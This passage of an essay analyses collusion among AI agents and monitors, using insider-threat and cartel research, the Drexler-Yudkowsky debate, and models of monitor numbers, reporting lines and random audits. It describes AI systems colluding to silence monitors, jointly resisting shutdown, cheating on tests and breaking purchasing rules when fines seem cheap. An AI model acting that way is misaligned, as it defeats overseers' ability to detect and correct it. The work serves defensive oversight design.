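- People who feel better protected may take more risks, which he calls overcompensation.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. This doesn't show that guards are less honest than other staff, since they often have better opportunities to steal.

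How much shirking matters depends heavily on one's assumptions. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's illustration, in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. It compares this with versions in which each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The figures below show the chance that the guards stop the attack, assuming that any one guard can stop it and that the guards fail independently.

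| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard | Each loses 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, six guards are useless because none of them makes any effort. Bunn finds this implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces. There was no public data on which version is closest to reality. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to measure what extra guards add, but weak evidence that they do harm.

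Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a simulation. Insiders made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking worsened the decline. Overcompensation alone did not cause a decline but left the system more exposed to insiders. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed while their number rose, which made infiltration easier. The result therefore shows only what happens when supervision doesn't keep up with the number of guards. At a panel at the Stanford research centre CISAC (2017), Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made both of them recognise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats.

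Bunn's most useful reply is that a larger guard force makes a two-person rule possible, so that nobody performs a critical task alone. If 2% of guards are corrupt, a force of 20 has a 33% chance of containing at least one corrupt guard, compared with 10% for a force of five. But if two guards must approve each action, and their corruption is independent, the chance that both are corrupt is only 0.04%. For two copies of one AI model that share a flaw, the chance stays at 2%.

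Shirking is probably easier to prevent among AI monitors than among people, because an owner doesn't have to tell each monitor that others are reading the same log. In a mutual monitoring network, however, the monitors would know this.

### What works against cartels

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against collusion into five groups and propose an AI version of each. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the proposals. All five face problems when the colluders are AI agents.

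| Measure | Example among people | Version for AI agents | Where it transfers badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion | Lower rewards in training, remove tools, exclude the agent | The owner bans one copy, and another with the same weights takes its place |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | The truck maker MAN confessed and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Give immunity or a bounty to the first agent that reports | The agent may not value the bounty, or may invent reports to get it |
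| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators screen electricity bids for suspicious patterns | Log every message, audit at random, replay events | Copies can act alike without any agreement |
| Market design | Sealed bids hide breaches of a cartel agreement | Limit messages, change partners, mix models | The same limits can hinder honest work and honest monitors |
| Governance | Agencies rotate staff who oversee an industry | Rotate monitors and separate them from operators | Replacing a monitor with a copy of itself changes little |

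*Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and agents that share them are copies of one model. Punishing one of these agents may not deter it. Companies have an interest in keeping their money, so fines can deter them, but an AI agent may not act to protect its score or survival. The company behind the model can instead retrain it, which changes all the copies. Chica, Guo and Lerman, whose simulation Idowu and colleagues describe, added a penalty for high prices to the learning rule of pricing programs, and collusion dropped to nearly zero as the penalty rose. Those programs were still learning, but lowering a deployed language model's score doesn't make it more cautious unless the company uses the score in further training or tells the model about it.

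Sanctions also require the owner to know whom to punish. A collusive habit may come from the training data or from how several agents interact, with no identifiable culprit. A developer could also change a sanctioned model slightly and release it under a new name. A registry of agents would help with this, but it would need a rule for how much a model must change before it counts as new.

Leniency programmes work by starting a race to confess. In the repeated game, a bounty of $r$ for breaking the bargain raises the required weight on the next round to

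$$\delta \ge \frac{2+r}{4+r}.$$

A bounty of 4 points raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. Breaking up a bargain between agents with a weight of 0.9 takes a bounty of more than 16 points, and at 0.99 it takes more than 196. If the agents don't value the bounty, $r$ is effectively zero and the threshold stays at 0.5. If they do, two colluders could take turns confessing to collect it. Colluders may also punish an agent that confessed, in any later game where they can recognise it. Banerjee, whom Idowu and colleagues also cite, proposes compensating the first pricing agent to cut its price if the others retaliate. If the promise is credible, the agents return to competitive prices without anyone having to pay.

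Of the methods used against cartels, monitoring probably transfers best to AI systems, because software can leave a much fuller record than a secret meeting between executives. An auditor can also rerun an episode without the messages between agents to see whether they still coordinate, which no regulator can do with a real cartel. But copies of one model often act alike without communicating, so this test is better at finding agreements that depend on messages than at ruling out collusion.

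Market design affects how much agents can see of one another. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving each agent a different partial view, delaying or combining feedback about other agents, and changing agents' names so that they can't form lasting partnerships. Each measure makes it harder for an agent to check that a partner has kept its promise. These measures can also make it harder to report a partner, because an agent can't identify a partner whose real identity is hidden. The owner can avoid this problem by keeping a private list of the agents' real identities.

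Mixing models makes agents less likely to arrive at the same strategy without communicating. Idowu and colleagues cite Keppo and colleagues' finding that larger and more varied groups of language-model agents colluded less on prices. However, agents that can't exchange messages can still coordinate through the timing or order of their actions, so restrictions on communication need regular testing.

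Governance works among people partly because of legal responsibility. A bidder who signs a false statement that they consulted nobody can go to prison for perjury, but an AI agent can produce the same statement at no risk. Separating roles is more promising, so that the team that trains agents to perform well doesn't set the threshold for detecting collusion. Even then, AI systems would do most of the overseeing, and they could be corrupted too.

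### Would far more capable systems coordinate against people?

The disagreement is sharpest over systems more capable than today's. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about AI safety for decades, argues that people could safely use highly capable AI systems without trusting any one of them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he proposes having some systems compete to produce plans and others compete to find faults in them. People would then choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out step by step, and further systems would monitor the work.

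Drexler argues that collusion would be fragile in such an arrangement. The many systems would have different training and opposing roles, communicate only through limited channels, decide one question at a time, and lack shared knowledge of their situation. A single system that refused to collude could expose a deception. He also argues that these features are good engineering anyway, since varied proposals and independent critics improve the answers.

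Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks this misjudges what such systems could do. If twenty systems much smarter than people would all benefit from cooperating, he sees no good reason to think people could trap them into betraying one another. In his view, each system could roughly predict how the others think, and so could cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People would be left out because they can't predict the systems well enough to be reliable partners.

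Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Drexler claims only that some arrangements resist collusion. Yudkowsky accepts that some sets of highly capable systems could include one that would betray the rest, and that weaker systems might fail to cooperate. But he doubts that people could produce such a set with current training methods, or that weaker systems could achieve enough before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler answers that weaker systems could help design and build defences first.

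#### How different are the systems?

Drexler's argument relies heavily on diversity. If each of twenty critics independently has a 10% chance of being honest, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. If all twenty are copies with the same disposition, the chance is 10%. Drexler accepts that copies may have to count as a single source of information. Current networks often use many copies of one model, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that models from different developers aren't very different either. But models can make the same errors without having the same goals, so this evidence weakens his premise without refuting it.

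His other conditions are also far from how companies now use agents. The web shop's five agents work together repeatedly and share a channel, and D's silence alone was enough to hide the purchase. This is the opposite of a system in which any one defector can spoil the plan. Drexler could fairly reply that a badly arranged network is no evidence against a well-arranged one. But a defector only matters if somebody reads its report and acts on it.

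Opposing goals are a weaker safeguard against collusion than they appear. Imagine two systems that each want control of the same resources and expect people to shut them down. If they cooperate to prevent the shutdown and then toss a coin for the resources, each has a 50% chance of getting them, which both prefer to certain shutdown. Yudkowsky argues that only systems with almost exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from a deal.

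Limiting how long the systems last is more promising. If a critic answers one question, keeps no memory and has no goals beyond that answer, later rounds don't affect its choices, so the repeated-game bargain fails. It is hard to make sure that the critic has no other goals. Long-running agents with memory, which companies increasingly want, lack this protection.

#### How well can they predict one another?

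Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need repeated rounds, but it does need accurate prediction. Take a single round with the same payoffs as before, and let an agent get nothing if it keeps the bargain while its partner breaks it. Suppose an agent believes that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability $m$. If it treats its own choice as evidence of what the partner will do, keeping the bargain is better when

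$$3m \;\ge\; 5(1-m) + m, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \ge \tfrac57 \approx 71\%.$$

Two copies with the same instructions could easily exceed this without communicating. An agent that treats its partner's choice as already fixed would break the bargain whatever the value of $m$, so the result also depends on how the systems reason about their partners' choices.

The requirement is much stricter for a large group in which one report ruins the plan. If each of nineteen others independently keeps the bargain 98% of the time, the chance that all of them do is 68%. If each keeps it 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to 98%. Yudkowsky expects highly capable systems to model one another this well, but nobody has tested this on such systems. The evidence from current agents is mixed. Copies of some models sabotage one another, while copies of others usually reach a truce.

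His claim that people could not be partners in a deal also seems too strong, at least for now. An owner can reward an agent for handing over a record that anyone can check, without having to predict the agent's thoughts. Such rewards become less useful if the evidence grows too complicated for people to understand, or if the systems stop expecting people to be able to keep their promises.

Yudkowsky also objects that to catch one another's deceptions, the systems have to become good at reasoning about other minds and about deceiving them. This objection applies even if they don't collude. He would prefer a system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts thinking about minds. That restriction would rule out a lot of useful work, including most of what the web shop's agents do. Still, an agent trained to find hidden agreements may well become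 better at hiding its own. An owner could reserve that training for monitors that do no other work, so that the agents with access to the backups and the bank account don't learn those skills.

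## How many monitors should watch each behaviour?

An extra monitor may catch what the others miss, but it is also another system that the others could bargain with. A simple model shows how these effects compare. Its numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured its inputs for a real network of AI monitors.

Suppose $k$ monitors review a harmful behaviour in the web shop. An honest monitor has a 20% chance of missing it. Each link between a monitor and the agent has a 1% chance of being corrupt, in which case the monitor protects the agent. All these events are independent.

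### One shared queue or separate lines

How much damage a corrupt monitor can do depends on how reports reach the owner. Suppose the monitors post their alerts in a shared queue, where any of them can close an alert. A single corrupt monitor can then silence all the others. The owner learns of the behaviour only if all $k$ links are honest and at least one monitor recognises it, so the chance that it goes unreported is

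$$1 - 0.99^k\,(1-0.2^k).$$

Now suppose each monitor has its own line to the owner, which the other monitors can't read or block. A monitor fails to report if it is corrupt (1%) or if it is honest and misses the behaviour (0.99 × 20% = 19.8%), which adds up to 20.8%. The behaviour goes unreported only if every monitor fails:

$$0.208^k.$$

| Monitors | Unreported with a shared queue | Unreported with separate lines |
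|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 0.19% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.04% |

With a shared queue, three monitors are best. A fourth lowers the chance that every monitor misses the behaviour from 0.8% to 0.16%, but it raises the chance of at least one corrupt link from 3.0% to 3.9%. With separate lines, each extra monitor helps, but those after the fourth help only a little.

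The best number for a shared queue depends on the inputs. If each monitor misses a fraction $m$ of harmful behaviours and each link is corrupt with probability $c$, going from $k$ monitors to $k+1$ helps as long as

$$m^k > \frac{c}{1-(1-c)\,m}.$$

The next table gives the best number of monitors, with the chance that the behaviour still goes unreported in brackets.

| Chance that a link is corrupt | Each monitor misses 10% | Each misses 20% | Each misses 40% |
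|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 (0.4%) | 5 (0.5%) | 7 (0.9%) |
| 1% | 2 (3.0%) | 3 (3.7%) | 5 (5.9%) |
| 5% | 2 (10.7%) | 2 (13.4%) | 3 (19.7%) |

A behaviour should have more monitors when the monitors are less reliable, and fewer when collusion is more likely. If each monitor misses 20% of cases, a single monitor is best only if at least one link in six is corrupt.

The chance of corruption may rise with the number of monitors, as it did in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of guards. If that chance is 1% per link with one monitor, 2% with two and 3% with three, the best number of monitors for a shared queue falls from three to two.

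Aircraft engines involve a similar trade-off, as Sagan explained in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures take out all the other engines. If failures are rare, the risk of losing every engine is then about a fifth lower with two engines than with one, but about a fifth higher with three. According to Sagan, Boeing chose two engines for its 777 after a similar analysis. The best number of monitors for the shared queue is larger because the model's corrupt links are much rarer than its misses.

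#### Can one honest monitor get a report out?

With four monitors, switching from a shared reporting queue to separate lines cuts unreported behaviour from 4.1% to 0.19%. Keeping the queue and halving every monitor's miss rate would cut it only to 3.95%. An owner with several monitors should therefore make sure reports get through before spending much on better monitors.

Real arrangements may fall somewhere in between. If a corrupt monitor silences the others only one time in ten, and otherwise only stays silent itself, the best number of monitors rises to five and 0.5% of behaviours go unreported. Bunn gives a similar example with human guards. If five guards face three attackers and one guard is on the attackers' side, the defenders are in serious trouble, but with 20 guards, one traitor shouldn't matter much.

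Separate lines produce more false alarms, because any monitor can raise one. If each of three monitors wrongly flags 5% of harmless behaviours, the owner receives at least one alarm for 14% of them. If the owner acts only when at least two monitors agree, they act on just 0.7% of harmless behaviours but miss 11.2% of harmful ones, compared with 0.9% when one report is enough. Following up single reports with a quick check is probably better than ignoring them.

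The model also leaves out the shirking that Sagan warned about. *Redundancy and Reliability* analyses a team whose members are all punished if nobody finds an error, and concludes that a larger team can be less reliable if the temptation to shirk is strong enough.

Adding monitors can make it more likely that nobody checks. Suppose there is an error that any check would find. A monitor loses 4 points by checking, and every monitor loses 100 points if nobody checks. A lone monitor always checks. With $n$ monitors that behave alike, each skips the check with the probability $q$ at which checking and skipping have equal expected losses, so $q^{n-1} = 0.04$. The chance that nobody checks is then 0.16% for two monitors, 0.8% for three and 1.8% for five. Rewarding each monitor for its own findings would reduce the incentive to skip.

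### Failures that affect every monitor

A failure that affects every monitor sets a floor, as the earlier example of a shared false record showed. If the log contains no trace of the behaviour 2% of the time, the chance that it goes unreported with separate lines becomes

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.208^k.$$

This is 2.9% for three monitors and never falls below 2%. With a shared queue, three monitors are still the best choice, but the chance of a missing report rises from 3.7% to 5.7%.

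Engineers know this limit well. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) estimates that about a tenth of failures typically have a common cause, which is close to the share in this example. Jones also finds that adding more than two or three identical units usually brings little improvement. AI monitors may well share more than a tenth of their failures, given the error correlations that Hossain et al. and others have measured.

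To lower the floor, Jones recommends using components that rely on different technologies, are physically separate, and share no power or control. If a second, independent record reduced the web shop's floor from 2% to 0.5%, three monitors would miss 1.4%, whereas no number of monitors could get below 2% with the original logs.

### Checking at random instead

The owner could also check only a random sample of behaviour and rely on penalties to deter the rest. Suppose a violation gains the agent $g$ if nobody checks it and costs the agent $L$ if somebody does. With a checking probability of $p$, the expected gain is

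$$(1-p)\,g - p\,L,$$

which is zero when

$$p = \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

If $L$ is 20 times $g$, checking slightly more than 4.8% of cases makes honesty the better choice. If a check recognises only 80% of violations, the owner has to check about 6% of cases. If monitoring everything takes 20% as much computing power as the work itself, as in OpenAI's estimate, monitoring 4.8% of cases takes only about 1% as much.

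The owner should fix the checking rate instead of letting the monitors choose it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI solver and an AI auditor that both adapt to their rewards. Suppose the auditor gains 10 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for each audit, and loses nothing for false alarms. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than 10% of answers are bad. The only equilibrium is at exactly 10%, whatever the solver's penalty. Doubling the difference between the solver's reward and its penalty halves the amount of auditing but doesn't reduce the share of bad answers.

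This balance is also unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues kept adjusting the rewards during training. This cut hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

Repeated audits can make up for a low checking rate if a violation stays visible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises 80% of the faults in them. One audit has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault, and three audits have about a 69% chance.

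*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends improving the inspections or aiming them better instead of adding auditors. Recognising every fault in the inspected controls would raise the three-year figure to 78%, and a fourth audit would raise it to 79%, so the better choice depends on the cost of each.

#### Do penalties deter AI systems?

A penalty affects a model only if the company uses it in training or tells the model about it. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive in training only if training makes the behaviour more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards. Penalties used in training can still fail to deter cheating. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a reliable checker examined up to a third of the answers that had passed a weaker check, and penalised those that involved cheating. In one test, 50% of answers late in training still involved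 cheating when the checker chose groups of answers at random, compared with 0.08% when it targeted groups where cheating paid. The random result comes from a single training run, but random audits also failed on another task. Even in theory, checking a third of answers deters cheating only if the penalty is at least twice the gain.

Penalties that a model only reads about can fail too. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models a purchasing job with a legal rule requiring certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. With no mention of a fine, Gemini 3 Flash always followed a firmly worded rule. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the model followed the rule only 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it again followed the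 rule every time.

A weak penalty can therefore be worse than none, because the model may treat the fine as a price. However, five of the twelve models still complied every time under the small fine. Each combination had at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little. Mentioning an urgent deadline also cut compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models when the rule was worded less firmly and the fine was small.

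Models may also fail to work out what an audit rule implies. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models almost always chose the report with the highest payoff when the prompt listed the payoffs. When they had to infer the payoffs from a description of the audit, they chose the truthful report much less often, even when it had the highest payoff.

Punishment by other agents seems even less reliable. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people with AI agents in a game where each player can put up to 20 tokens into a shared pot. Allowing players to punish one another raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered the agents' contributions slightly.

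Some models respond to being watched even when there is no penalty. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Telling it that an AI reviewer would read the transcript cut this to 8. Telling it not to write special cases for the tests cut it to 1, so a clear rule worked better than the threat of review. Some cheating continued even when the model was told that every session would be reviewed, so an owner can't assume that a 4.8% chance of a check would stop it.

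#### Harms that need happen only once

At a checking rate of 4.8%, an average of 20 violations go unchecked before one is checked. This may be acceptable for small unauthorised purchases, but not for deleted backups. Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and it fails if the violation lets the agent escape punishment. For harms like these, the owner needs to check every attempt before the action takes effect.

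### Complete coverage doesn't need every link

Complete coverage means that every harmful behaviour is visible to at least one monitor, whereas a complete monitoring graph is one in which every agent monitors every other. A complete graph of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)$ links, while giving each agent $k$ monitors takes only $kn$.

| Agents | One monitor each | Three monitors each | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
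| 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 380 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 999,000 |

The difference is small in the web shop but much larger in a large network. With 100 agents and a 1% chance of corruption per link, we would expect 3 corrupt links with three monitors per agent and 99 in the complete graph. Each behaviour in the complete graph would also have 99 monitors. If they shared a queue, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was corrupt, in which case the owner would receive no report.

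Even with three monitors per agent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 links is corrupt. Each monitor should therefore be able to close alerts only about the agents it monitors. If a corrupt monitor could close any alert in the network, nearly all reports would disappear.

Even the complete graph doesn't guarantee complete coverage. In the web shop, its 20 links miss the evidence for both the deleted backups and the split leak. Three outside monitors that each read all five command logs and the hosting company's records would need only 18 links, and each would receive that evidence. The agents would also have no monitoring roles to trade for favours, though an agent might want to exploit each outside monitor's broad view. Minimum test assignments, discussed earlier, need far fewer links than the complete graph, but they identify faulty agents and don't ensure that every behaviour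 is visible to at least one monitor.

### How large a team can one supervisor handle?

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks a related question: how many AI workers should an owner employ when their individual effort is hard to measure? Each worker receives a bonus based on a noisy measure of the team's output. In Ray's model, the noise grows faster than the team does. If its variance grows with the square of the number of workers, the best team size is

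$$n = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{A\,r\,c}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the measurement noise, $A$ sets how strongly the noise depends on team size, $r$ is how much the agents dislike uncertain pay, and $c$ is the cost of their effort. If $\sigma$ doubles, the owner does best to halve the team and keep the bonus at half the value of the output.

Ray then adds a supervising agent that can reduce the noise at a cost. Better supervisors can handle larger teams. Under the same assumption about noise, halving the cost of the supervisor's effort doubles the best team size.

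These results concern how many workers a supervisor should have, not how many monitors each behaviour needs. The model assumes identical workers that respond to pay, a single supervisor, and low effort as the only problem, so it leaves out bribery, false reports and harmful behaviour that the supervisor doesn't recognise. Ray also interprets a stronger dislike of uncertain pay as a stronger preference for safety, and finds that it leads to smaller teams and less monitoring. This finding follows from the cost of paying agents to accept risk. An owner worried about a leaked customer list might also want a smaller team, but would have little reason to monitor it less.
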